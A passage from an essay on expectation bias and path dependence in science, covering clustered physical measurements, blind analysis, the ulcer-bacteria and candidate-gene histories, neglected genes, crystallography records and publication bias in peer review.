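Other cases fit the idea better. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* collects several, beginning with Saturn. Through his first telescope, Galileo saw what looked like a planet with a large moon on each side, and other early observers drew the same thing. The historian Albert Van Helden concluded that they did so because of Galileo's report, not the quality of their telescopes. Jeng adds that most people today see a ring even in a very blurred picture, but the comparison is a little unfair because they have seen pictures of the ring before.

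A clearer case began in 1915, when Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their model predicted 1, and they found 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2, so they were off by almost ten times their stated error. At about the same time, Samuel Barnett independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, saying that 1.0 was within his error.

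Barnett had the right answer and gave it up. His decision may have been reasonable, since both the theory he knew and Einstein and de Haas's rival experiment favoured 1. Their claim was not much earlier than his, so its authority probably mattered more than its date. Other groups later obtained values closer to 2, while de Haas kept getting lower ones (1.2, 1.11 and 1.55). The historian Peter Galison has suggested that Einstein and de Haas corrected the errors that raised their result and left alone those that lowered it, much as Birge would have predicted.

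Physicists use a parameter written |η₊₋| to describe the size of CP violation, a slight difference in behaviour between matter and antimatter. Six measurements of this parameter made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate later ones differ from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff report that nothing in the experimental procedures explains the change. The early teams may have been influenced by each other's results, or their experiments may have shared a fault that nobody has identified.

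People who write about bias tend to pick striking examples, so to find out how common the pattern is, we need samples chosen without regard to how striking they are.

### Thousands of measurements at once

Henrion and Fischhoff's study, first published in 1986, examined past measurements of several fundamental constants. According to Jeng, their graph of the speed of light twice shows results clustering around one value for years and then jumping to another, often by many times the stated error.

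For most constants, however, they found that results were more spread out than the stated errors allowed, because experimenters had been too confident. Youden had already written in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that two laboratories' values for a constant almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. The official averages have the same weakness. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, shows that the recommended values of the Planck constant since 1941 repeatedly jump by more than their errors, for instance between 1950 and 1952.

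A set of measurements can show both too much scatter and a bandwagon effect. Results from one decade may cluster tightly around one value and those from the next decade around another, leaving the whole collection widely spread. Researchers can detect this only by taking the dates into account.

The one exception in Henrion and Fischhoff's study was a quantity whose correct value everyone knew in advance. The US National Bureau of Standards maintained a standard ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and experimenters measured its ratio to the theoretical definition. If all the calibrations were right, the ratio should be exactly one. The results clustered so tightly around one that the probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 200. Jeng interprets this as bias, which is probably right, but the study covered several constants, so one unusual result is weaker evidence than the 1 in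 200 figure suggests.

Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, analysed about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined error. If the error estimates were correct and the errors followed a bell curve, about 5 per cent of pairs would differ by more than two combined errors. The actual share was 16 per cent in both nuclear and particle physics, and 18 per cent in medical research.

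Bailey also included tests in which many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results. In these tests, 35 per cent of pairs differed by more than two combined errors, and 12 per cent by more than five. We would expect this if knowing the expected value normally hides some of the disagreement. But the comparison is rough, because many of these tests involved difficult chemical analyses. Large disagreements were much rarer when six experienced national laboratories measured physical standards, so skill and the difficulty of the task matter a good deal.

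Bailey's most direct evidence is that physics measurements agree better when they were published close together in time, while medical measurements show no such pattern. He concludes that either expectations or common methods bias the physics results, but he cannot tell which. The medical exception perhaps favours common methods. As he notes, physics relies on steadily changing technology, while medical trials use much the same methods from one decade to the next. If physicists agree with their contemporaries because they use the same generation of instruments, medicine shouldn't show the effect. But medical results have large random errors, which could hide a small bias of either kind.

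Another test checks whether results fall closer to the average that existed before each measurement or to the eventual world average. It divides each result's distance from the average by the result's stated error, squares it, and adds up the squares. If the stated errors are correct, the total should be about equal to the number of results. *Blind Analyses*, a set of UBC lecture slides, gives the totals for four properties of subatomic particles. Measured from the earlier averages, the total was 131.2, against an expected 83. Measured from the eventual world averages, it was 249.7, against an expected 82, so by this measure the results were closer to the earlier averages.

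The eventual average is presumably much closer to the truth than the earlier, cruder averages, so independent results should fit it better. In fact, they fitted the earlier averages much better. This is strong evidence that new results resembled old ones, but the reason is unclear, because new experiments may also have used similar equipment. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the averages, wrote in 1980 that they usually don't change much, though large changes do occur. If the four properties were picked for their unusual histories, they would exaggerate the general pattern.

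Results can also agree too well without any jump. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) shows measurements comparing the lifetimes of different B mesons, which are short-lived particles. The same sum of squares was 4.5, when about 13 was expected. Independent results with correctly estimated errors would agree this closely less than 2 per cent of the time. Overestimating the errors would have the same effect, though Youden's and Bailey's findings suggest that physicists do not usually do this.

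### The distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud

Astronomers have had the most detailed argument about expectation and shared methods, over the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own. They use this distance to work out the distances of other galaxies. They state it on a logarithmic scale called the distance modulus, where 18.50 means about 163,000 light years and a difference of 0.10 means a difference of about 5 per cent in distance.

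Before 2001, published values for the distance modulus of the Large Magellanic Cloud, a logarithmic measure of its distance, ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8. In 2001, a large Hubble Space Telescope project reviewed earlier work and adopted 18.50 ± 0.10, which most astronomers accepted. In *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures*, Schaefer (2007) collected 31 values from after 2002 and found that 30 were within 0.10 of 18.50. Twenty-one were within half their own stated error of 18.50, but he expected only twelve. He calculated that a mismatch this large would occur only 0.23 per cent of the time if the stated errors were correct.

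Schaefer considered whether the papers shared data, but found substantial overlap in only two of the 31. He also thought it absurd that most astronomers had suddenly begun to state errors twice as large as they should. The remaining explanation was the bandwagon effect. An astronomer has to choose among several reasonable corrections and data sets, and one who gets an unpopular answer may well try a different combination.

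As a check, he looked at the neighbouring Small Magellanic Cloud. Astronomers measure its distance in the same ways, but the Hubble project had not set a value for it. If better methods had caused the clustering, it should have appeared there too. For the large cloud, the typical gap between a measurement and the accepted value fell from 1.24 times the stated error in the late 1990s to 0.43 times after 2002. For the small cloud, the figure rose from 1.0 to 1.2, but only five measurements of it date from after 2002.

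De Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, compiled 233 values from 1990 to 2013 and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Schaefer's statistical test assumes independent results, and showed that many of the results were not independent. Between 2001 and 2009, astronomers published 37 distances based on Cepheids (pulsating stars whose rhythm reveals their true brightness) and similar stars. At least 22 of these distances used a single catalogue, OGLE II, and most also used the same few sets of nearby stars to calibrate the brightness. Of 18 papers using another type of variable star, seven relied wholly or partly on one sample.

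The disagreement is partly about what "independent" means. Schaefer treated papers as independent if they used data on the galaxy from the same catalogue but calibrated it differently. De Grijs and colleagues did not, and they have the better case, because an error in the catalogue would affect all of these papers.

The timing doesn't settle whether OGLE II caused the change. The catalogue became available in a convenient form in 1999, and allowing astronomers up to two years to use it brings us to 2001, the year of the Hubble result. Schaefer thought the catalogue had arrived too early to cause the change, while de Grijs and colleagues thought the delay was about right. They also admitted that they could not rule out some publication bias, and they blamed such bias for an earlier tendency of values to fall into a "short" group near 18.3 and a "long" group near 18.6.

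In 2013 another team used pairs of stars that eclipse each other to obtain a distance modulus of 18.493, with a systematic error of 0.047. The accepted value was about right, and astronomers who ended up near it may just have been measuring well. The risk was overconfidence in how precisely the distance was known. Schaefer warned his colleagues to treat it as uncertain by 0.10 rather than 0.02. Despite the argument, de Grijs and colleagues recommended nearly the same uncertainty, with a value of 18.49 ± 0.09.

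At least one similar case showed no sign of an effect. Malkin (2013), in *Analysis of Determinations of the Distance between the Sun and the Galactic Center*, reasoned that if astronomers had clustered around a wrong value, their results would slowly drift towards the right one. He found no significant drift in 52 results from 1992 to 2011. An earlier study had found a large drift, but Malkin showed that it had left out several high values from the early years and several low ones from the later years. That is a good reason to be wary of incomplete lists, including the one for the electron. However, Malkin's own test can't detect clustering around a correct value, and its margin of error would allow a drift of roughly 5 per cent over the twenty years.

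### Fifty years of helium

About a quarter of the ordinary matter that came out of the Big Bang was helium, and cosmologists use the exact fraction to test their theories. In *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances*, Husain, de Grijs and Bono (2026) collected 143 values published from the late 1960s to 2022. The values drew closer together over time, as they should when methods improve, but not smoothly. The researchers found shifts around 2006 and 2012 in the largest group, 72 values from glowing gas clouds in other galaxies.

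They then checked where the data came from. Only about half of the gas-cloud values rested entirely on new observations. Three research groups had produced more than half of the values, and other researchers repeatedly reused two samples of galaxies from the 1990s. This shared data explains part of the agreement. Values based on the later sample were systematically higher than the rest, so a meta-analysis that treated all the published results as independent would give an average that was too high and looked too precise.

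Between 2018 and 2022, six studies used separate observations to measure the primordial helium mass fraction, and all obtained values around 0.245 to 0.247, close to the 0.2463 implied by the Planck satellite's measurements of the early universe. Husain and colleagues think such close agreement is unlikely to be pure chance, and suggest that shared assumptions or anchoring on the expected value may have contributed.

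This may be too suspicious. Six good measurements of the same number should agree, and their agreement is strange only if it is closer than their errors allow. The shift around 2012 also has legitimate scientific causes. Physicists published better calculations of how brightly helium glows, and astronomers began to use an infrared helium line that made the gas clouds easier to model. But the first Planck results appeared in 2013, so a better method and a stronger expectation again arrived almost together. Even with that expectation, the most recent value in the collection, from 2022, was substantially lower, although a 2026 analysis has since found a value in line with Planck's.

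### Telling expectation from shared methods

Isaac's title comes from a story about a retired sea captain in Zanzibar who fires a gun every day at noon. He sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. The two men always agree and neither is biased, but both could be an hour off. A scientist can try to separate this kind of agreement from the effect of expectation by varying one while holding the other constant.

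One way to tell whether expectation or a faulty method is keeping measurements near the accepted value is to change the method while everybody still knows that value. If the results then move quickly, the old method was probably at fault. This is roughly what happened with the electron's charge, where X-ray measurements corrected Millikan's figure within about three years of the first attempt in SciPython's list. If several different methods give the same wrong answer, as Birge believed they had for the speed of light, expectation becomes more likely. But the methods must really differ. Anderson and Hüttel, for example, measured the speed of light with the same kind of electrical shutter and needed the same correction for air.

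A cleaner test keeps the method and removes the expectation. In a *blind analysis*, researchers don't see the final answer until they have finished their calculations. Jeng describes how William Fairbank's group used one in its search for free quarks, particles that should carry a third of an electron's charge. On three small metal spheres, the group had measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly what the theory required. The calculations were complicated, and critics suspected that the group had unconsciously steered them. The researchers therefore added a random number to the original data, repeated the calculations without knowing the number, and only then subtracted it. This time they got +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory. The apparatus and the data were the same, so a shared method can't explain the change.

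Historians can't run old experiments blind, but they can compare groups of results. If shared data cause the excess agreement, it should disappear among studies that used new data. If expectation causes it, it should remain in those studies and be weaker for quantities with no accepted value. Schaefer's comparison with the Small Magellanic Cloud was meant to test that last prediction.

Researchers can also look for uneven checking, in which unexpected results get more scrutiny than expected ones. In the first experiment to measure the pressure of light, Ernest Nichols and Gordon Hull reported a result within 1 per cent of the theoretical value. Later physicists found several mistakes in their arithmetic, including logarithms to the wrong base, and the corrected result was off by 10 per cent. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if the mistakes had spoiled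 the agreement. In the 1960s, physicists who believed that a certain particle's signal had two peaks threw out whole runs of data in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complicated that they could always find something wrong with a run.

Such evidence usually turns up only when somebody goes through the notebooks or repeats the calculations. A published paper lists the errors its authors found, but rarely the result they had when they stopped looking.

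## How does an early claim decide which questions get studied?

An early claim can change a field's agenda in two ways. It can close a question. Hsu, for example, had clear slides of human chromosomes but used them to study something else, because the count of 48 seemed settled. An early claim can also keep researchers working around the first promising result while they neglect the rest of the subject. Showing that the claim caused either effect takes some work, because researchers may simply have gone where the work was easiest.

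### Did one report stop the search for ulcer bacteria?

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The major cause is the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified in Australia in the early 1980s. Some doctors had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century, but by the 1950s most doctors blamed acid, stress or a mixture of causes.

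Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) question the usual explanation in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined the stomach lining of 1,180 people and found no bacteria. He had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly, although Freedberg and Barron, whose 1940 paper he cited, had stressed the value of a silver stain. Marshall and three co-authors later wrote that Palmer's study "established the dogma that bacteria could not live in the human stomach". Philosophers of science took up the story, and Kevin Zollman used it to illustrate a well-known model of how scientists share results.

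Radomski and colleagues checked whether there had been much research into a bacterial cause of peptic ulcer for Palmer's study to stop. They collected English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953 and searched the text of 162 of them. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discusses the idea in any detail. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appears in 145.

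They also searched the wider PubMed database for papers on peptic ulcer that mentioned bacteria. They found 10 from 1943 to 1953 and 13 from 1954 to 1964, about 0.4 per cent of all ulcer papers in each period. If Palmer had ended an active line of research, that share should have dropped. The comparison is crude, because the numbers are tiny and most of the first ten papers concerned something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. But the lack of relevant papers also means there was very little research for Palmer to end.

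Researchers had reasons to lose interest in a bacterial cause of ulcers long before 1954. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories could not reproduce their results. Edward Rosenow, the best known of them, thought that streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the source. The surgery was dangerous, and in practice it could not remove every source. Meanwhile, the acid explanation led to a useful treatment. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and from 1943 he treated patients by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. The operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which made stress look like a plausible cause.

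The study covers only work in English, and PubMed holds few papers from the early 1940s, so it cannot show when the decline began. Radomski and colleagues also lacked the citation records to trace how many people relied on Palmer. He may well have discouraged somebody who would otherwise have looked again. But researchers reported bacteria in the stomach in 1946 and 1953, before his paper, and again in 1960 and 1966. Each time they gave the bacteria no role in causing ulcers and still believed that healthy stomachs were sterile. Palmer seems to have confirmed a belief that his colleagues already held.

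His report therefore explains little about why the search stopped, though it may partly explain why nobody restarted it sooner. According to *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism*, Steer hinted at a link between the bacterium and ulcers in 1975, so the search could have restarted before Warren and Marshall's work. General acceptance took longer, and *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses* dates it to 1994, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) endorsed the bacterial explanation.

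The slogan "no acid, no ulcer", which Karl Schwarz coined in 1910, is a better candidate for the first authoritative claim. It was partly right, because reducing acid did help patients. Researchers could neglect the bacterial explanation without anyone refuting it, because the focus on acid gave doctors treatments to offer and researchers further questions to study. Deferring to the slogan was reasonable up to a point, but Šešelja and Straßer, whose earlier assessment Radomski and colleagues discuss, argued that the bacterial explanation was still worth pursuing in the 1950s and that researchers already had the means to answer the main objections.

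### The serotonin transporter gene

Research on depression shows the opposite problem, with too much work on one gene. Genes account for about 37 per cent of the variation in people's risk of depression, according to twin studies. Early researchers could afford to test only a few genetic variants, so they chose *candidate genes* that seemed likely to matter. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. One stretch of DNA near this gene, 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version. It was a sensible place to start because it varies between many people and was easy to measure, and because theories of depression gave serotonin a central role.

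The first studies of candidate genes found promising links with depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. Border and colleagues (2019) report in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* that some critics decided the first findings were flukes, while others looked for reasons why a real effect might come and go. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the short version of the serotonin transporter gene. By July 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations, and many researchers had turned to testing how the same variants interacted with people's circumstances. Others tested different variants in the same genes.

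After a failed replication, researchers often asked a new question about the same gene when they might have turned to other parts of the genome. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a 2013 search for papers on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes and agreed on very few. Five meta-analyses of 5-HTTLPR estimated the increase in the odds of depression at 5 to 20 per cent, and only some of these estimates were statistically significant.

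The studies were far too small to settle the matter. Border and colleagues calculate that it would take about 34,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even the strongest single variant from a recent genome-wide study. A review of 103 studies of gene–environment interactions from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345, roughly a hundredth of that. In the same review, 96 per cent of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27 per cent of replication attempts were. A researcher reading the literature would have kept seeing new positive results.

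Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression, in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They specified their main analyses in advance, used several definitions of depression, and checked whether childhood abuse, trauma in adulthood or poverty changed a variant's effect. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants was associated with depression, either alone or in interaction with these experiences. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

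Defenders of candidate genes had objected that large studies measured depression poorly, left out repeat variants such as 5-HTTLPR and ignored the environment. Border and colleagues addressed all three points. They showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result, and they inferred the missing repeat variants from neighbouring DNA, with at least 92 per cent accuracy in a separate check. Most of their analyses covered people of European ancestry, so they could have missed an effect confined to other populations, but the original studies had not claimed such a narrow effect.

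It is less clear how much the early claims are to blame for this. Researchers had picked out the gene because of a theory about serotonin and a cheap test, before anybody had a result. The early positive reports better explain why researchers kept studying candidate genes once they could scan the whole genome. Interest in these genes had not declined by 2016, when the survey by Border and colleagues ended. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covers studies published as late as March 2019. Another review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, still discusses reports that candidate genes alter the effect of exercise, although it warns that a large and reliable effect from one common variant is statistically unlikely.

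### Why most human genes get little attention

Research in human genetics is similarly concentrated, with about 5 per cent of protein-coding genes accounting for half of the publications. Early claims are a plausible cause, since a gene that already has a literature is easier to write about. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tested how much of the concentration they could explain without early claims.

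Stoeger and colleagues collected 430 physical, chemical and biological properties of each gene, such as its length and the amount of protein that cells make from it. They trained a computer model on 90 per cent of the genes and used it to predict how many papers had been published on each of the rest. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 one no better than chance. Fifteen of the properties predicted the numbers almost as well as all 430, and many of those 15 affect how easily researchers could study a gene with older laboratory methods. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in animals and other laboratory organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87.

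Convenience therefore seems to explain much of the inequality, but when a gene was first reported also matters. Genes that had appeared in print by 1991 made up 16 per cent of the total but accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. Adding the year of a gene's first report improved the original prediction from 0.64 to 0.75.

The properties that make a gene convenient to study also predict which genes researchers found early, so an early first report may only mean that a gene is easy to work on. Comparing members of one gene family is fairer because they are chemically similar. The first member to get a number, such as AKT1, tends to have more papers than the second, AKT2. This looks like cumulative advantage, though researchers might have found the first member first because it was easier to detect.

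Researchers now have less reason to choose genes for convenience. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27 per cent of genes had never been the subject of a full paper, but that data which could guide an experiment already existed for 83 per cent of these. The properties that made these genes hard for earlier researchers to detect should no longer prevent their study. The most studied genes are three to five times more likely to show genetic signs of importance, so attention is not arbitrary. But the properties of genes, together with the dates when researchers first reported related genes in animals, predicted NIH funding better (0.70) than known links to disease did (0.43).

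A newer paper, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examines where neglected genes drop out of research that measures thousands of genes at once. The experiments often detect these genes, but authors shift towards familiar ones when they summarise and write up their results. Later researchers then keep to the same familiar genes.

That finding is evidence that instruments are not the main cause, at least for recent work. It does not prove that authors are biased, since they may choose a familiar gene because they can explain what their result might mean, while an obscure one might take years to understand. Stoeger and colleagues also warn that working on little-studied genes could be a career risk for junior scientists.

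### The streetlight effect

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) showed that sensible researchers with accurate information can end up searching much like a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because that is where the light is.

In one of their numerical examples, five researchers choose among five projects, once in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project that someone tried. In the second round, anyone can choose one of those projects, and sharing it does not reduce its value.

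If they start with no information, the researchers do best to spread out across all five projects and then all move to the best one. Each earns 14.6 on average, and there is a 67 per cent chance that somebody finds a project worth 15.

Now suppose that an earlier study has already shown one project to be worth 6. An untried project is worth only 3.6 on average, so a researcher who explores alone gives up 2.4 in the first round, but she has a one-in-five chance of gaining an extra 9 in the second, which is worth 1.8 on average. Every researcher therefore does better by taking the 6 twice, so they earn 12 each and nobody finds the project worth 15. If one had explored, she would have lost 0.6 on average, but each of the other four would have gained 1.8.

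A researcher who explores a new project takes the risk herself, while her colleagues get most of the benefit. This isn't anchoring, because nobody overrates the known project. The problem arises only if the known project is better than a blind try but worse than the best one available. The best project must also be rare enough that looking for it is a bad bet for one person, but common enough that it is a good bet for the group. A disappointing early result does little harm, because it leaves everyone with a reason to look elsewhere.

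Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a similar game online with 180 people, with gems hidden behind five mountains. When groups saw one middling gem at the start, the share of hidden mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower than in groups that saw nothing. They were also 56 per cent less likely to find the best gem, and earned about 5 per cent less. Seeing a poor gem made no significant difference. The effect weakened when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could.

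Two rare diseases suggest how an early claim might steer research in a real field. Tangier disease leaves people with extremely little HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which then attracted most of the attention. Researchers did not find the true cause, in another gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes growths in the colon, turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had received similar numbers of publications, but the pair was chosen because it fits the pattern.

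Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this systematically using a database of links between genes and diseases reported from 1980 to 2019, each scored for the strength of its evidence. They compared diseases whose best lead before 2000 was middling with diseases that had only weak leads, and found that a middling lead made a later breakthrough less likely. The paper's 2025 revision gives the gap as 11 percentage points in the results section but 16 in the abstract, and the average delay as 1.7 years in one place but 2.8 in another. In a separate analysis, the number of new genes that researchers tested each year, relative to the number of papers, fell by 24 per cent of its average after a middling find, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

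Some diseases may have no strong gene to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at diseases for which researchers eventually found a strong gene, and a middling early lead was still associated with a longer wait. They also used the fact that researchers tend to start with genes that have a counterpart in mice, because the work is cheaper. The share of these genes that are middling leads varies by disease. If that variation is due to chance, it effectively randomizes which diseases get middling early leads.

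The second answer is clever but not entirely convincing. A disease with many middling genes among those shared with mice may have many middling genes altogether and no single strong cause, which would make breakthroughs rarer whatever researchers had found first. The scores also rise with the number of sources that support a link, so a gene that gets more attention can earn a higher score. The experiment is good evidence that people can behave this way, and the genetic data make it likely that scientists sometimes do, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

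The effect was strongest in diseases with few researchers, where a middling lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 17 points. It was not significant in the most crowded quarter of diseases. That fits the model, since researchers who compete for credit have more reason to try something new. But it means the model doesn't explain well what happened in depression research, which had plenty of competitors. The model also assumes that the early finding is true, as it was for Tangier disease, where the lead was real but modest. Researchers working on the serotonin transporter gene were probably following a false lead.

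The difficulty of changing topics makes this worse. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used NIH funding calls on specified topics to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on, and found that even a small change required substantial expected funding. Myers thought the expense might still be worthwhile, because the calls attracted more productive scientists. Training and equipment could keep scientists on a topic even if nobody had made an authoritative claim about it. But a claim that attracts researchers early in their careers can keep them on its topic for a long time, because by the time they doubt it they have skills that are hard to replace.

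### A century of crystal structures

Crystallography, the study of how atoms are arranged in solids, is one of the few fields with a record long enough to show whether researchers explore less as a subject ages. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, analysed 167,500 inorganic crystals reported between 1913 and 2015. They described each crystal by its elements and the arrangement of its atoms, used a computer to sort similar crystals into families, and dated each family by its earliest member. The share of new entries that started a new family fell from 40.2 per cent in the 1930s to 2.6 per cent in the 2010s.

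Most of the fall is what we should expect from any growing collection, not a sign that the field has stopped exploring, because the more a collection holds, the less likely the next item is to be of a new kind. The number of entries also grew, from 1,239 in the 1930s to 26,650 between 2010 and 2015. Applying the percentages to those totals gives roughly 500 new families in the 1930s and 700 in the later, shorter period. New families were appearing about twice as fast per year, while entries were arriving about 36 times as fast. The method probably also misses some recent families, because it discards very small ones and there has been little time to find structures related to one reported in 2014.

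Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by randomly shuffling the publication dates 200 times and recalculating the shares. Up to the 1960s, the real share of entries that opened new families was lower than in the shuffled records. From the 1970s it was higher, about ten times higher in the 1980s to 2000s. So the long decline isn't evidence that crystallographers became less adventurous. If anything, early crystallographers stuck more closely to familiar structures than chance would predict.

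Part of the later excess may come from researchers crowding into a new area soon after it opens, so it is not clear proof of boldness either. Shuffling scatters a family's members across the whole century, so the first one usually falls early, but the members of real families often appear close together in time. For example, all 378 members of the copper-oxide superconductor family date from 1987 or later.

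Filling up explains most of the falling percentage, but that doesn't mean chemists have run out of possible structures. Nguyen and colleagues also examined five sets of crystals that exist only as computer proposals, including two from AI systems. Between 24 and 47 per cent of these crystals fitted families known by 2010, compared with 61 per cent of the new formulas that experimenters reported after then. Many of the proposed crystals therefore fall outside the known families, although nobody knows how many of them chemists could make. Nguyen and colleagues think that experimenters stay near known structures mainly because a structure far from any known one is hard to make.

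They call the pattern "path-dependent", but they mean only that new crystals tend to resemble old ones. The record cannot show that chemists would have ended up with a different set of families if they had started from different crystals. A known crystal structure works more like the mouse genes, as an easier place to begin, than like the count of 48 chromosomes or the slogan about acid, which others deferred to as answers.

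An early claim can widen a search as well as narrow it. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs of superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance, at unusually high temperatures in a copper oxide. Chemists had not made any superconductors in this family before, and within a year they had started making others.

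## How does an early claim affect which results are published and cited?

A researcher who reopens a settled question still has to publish the answer, and colleagues have to notice it. The cytologists who counted 46 chromosomes before 1956 did not get as far as publishing that count, so other fields offer better evidence. Some of it comes from experiments that gave reviewers versions of the same study with different results.

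### Do reviewers prefer positive results or accepted ones?

Some reviewers may prefer positive results, meaning ones that report an effect or a difference, and others may prefer results that agree with what they already accept. These preferences usually favour the same papers, because most accepted claims are that something has an effect. They favour different papers when the accepted claim is negative, such as the old belief that nothing lives in a healthy stomach. A reviewer who preferred positive results would have welcomed a report of bacteria there, even though it would have drawn distrust from reviewers who preferred results that fit the belief.

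In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported positive, negative or mixed results, or none at all. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results went against their own theoretical views, though those views can differ from the field's settled answer. The reviewers also agreed poorly with one another, and with at least four versions of the manuscript, each version had fewer than 20 reviewers on average. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

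Jonathan Koehler tested the effect of prior beliefs more directly in 1993, with science graduate students and with working scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated a study more highly when its result agreed with what they believed, and the students did so more when they held the belief strongly. The effect was larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Koehler pointed out that some of this may be defensible. A cytologist who counted 46 chromosomes in 1930, for example, had good reason to suspect her slide, because the accepted number was 48.

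The reviewers in a trial that Emerson and colleagues published in 2010 are harder to defend. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, and they scored its methods higher although the methods sections were identical. They also found more errors in the no-difference version. The same errors must have been in both, so reviewers of the positive version overlooked more of them, much as Nichols and Hull overlooked their bad arithmetic when it gave the expected pressure of light.

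The orthopaedic trial is good evidence that reviewers prefer positive results, but it cannot show what they would have done if "no difference" had been the accepted answer. In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Elson and colleagues (2020) took a step towards separating a preference for positive results from a preference for accepted ones. They varied both a study's originality and the statistical significance of its main result during a conference's actual peer review, mainly to show that such experiments are feasible and worthwhile. Originality matters here because checking an accepted claim is, almost by definition, unoriginal.

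Journals mostly publish positive results. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* reports that 97 per cent of articles with significance tests in four psychology journals supported their hypothesis in a 1959 survey, as did over 92 per cent of papers in psychology and psychiatry in a 2010 survey. Researchers may have become good at picking true hypotheses, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high.

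Several studies cited by Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* suggest that much of the bias against negative results comes from researchers who never write them up. Reviewers are therefore probably not the main reason for the shortage of negative results, though researchers may be guessing correctly what editors want.

### Chang's inverted proteins

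In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute in California, published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across the membrane of the bacterium *E. coli*. It attracted a lot of attention because it was the first complete structure of an ABC transporter, a large family that includes proteins that pump antibiotics out of bacteria and chemotherapy drugs out of cancer cells. The structure was wrong because a data-analysis program in Chang's laboratory had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the map his team used to build it. The same program caused errors in four later papers. When Chang discovered the mistake in 2006, he moved quickly to retract all five. Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* reports that the papers had 729 citations by then.

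Some researchers had evidence against the structure well before that. David Clarke of the University of Toronto told *Science* that his team had struggled to persuade journals to accept biochemical studies that contradicted the structure (Miller, *A Scientist's Nightmare*, 2006). He also said that on grant panels where he had served, applicants whose preliminary results disagreed with Chang's papers "were given a rough time". The structural biologist Gregory Petsko wrote in *And the second shall be first* (2007) that a number of scientists had been unable to publish contradictory results, and that he knew of at least one who had lost a grant because of them.

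A preference for positive results does not explain this well, because Clarke's team had positive findings of its own, which didn't fit the accepted picture. The case is therefore better evidence than the orthopaedic trial that an accepted claim can keep rival findings out of print.

This evidence is still testimony, and people gave it after everyone knew who had been right. Journals reject many papers, and nobody has published the rejected manuscripts or their reviews, so we can't tell how many of the manuscripts had other faults. Clarke's account of the grant panels carries more weight because he was present.

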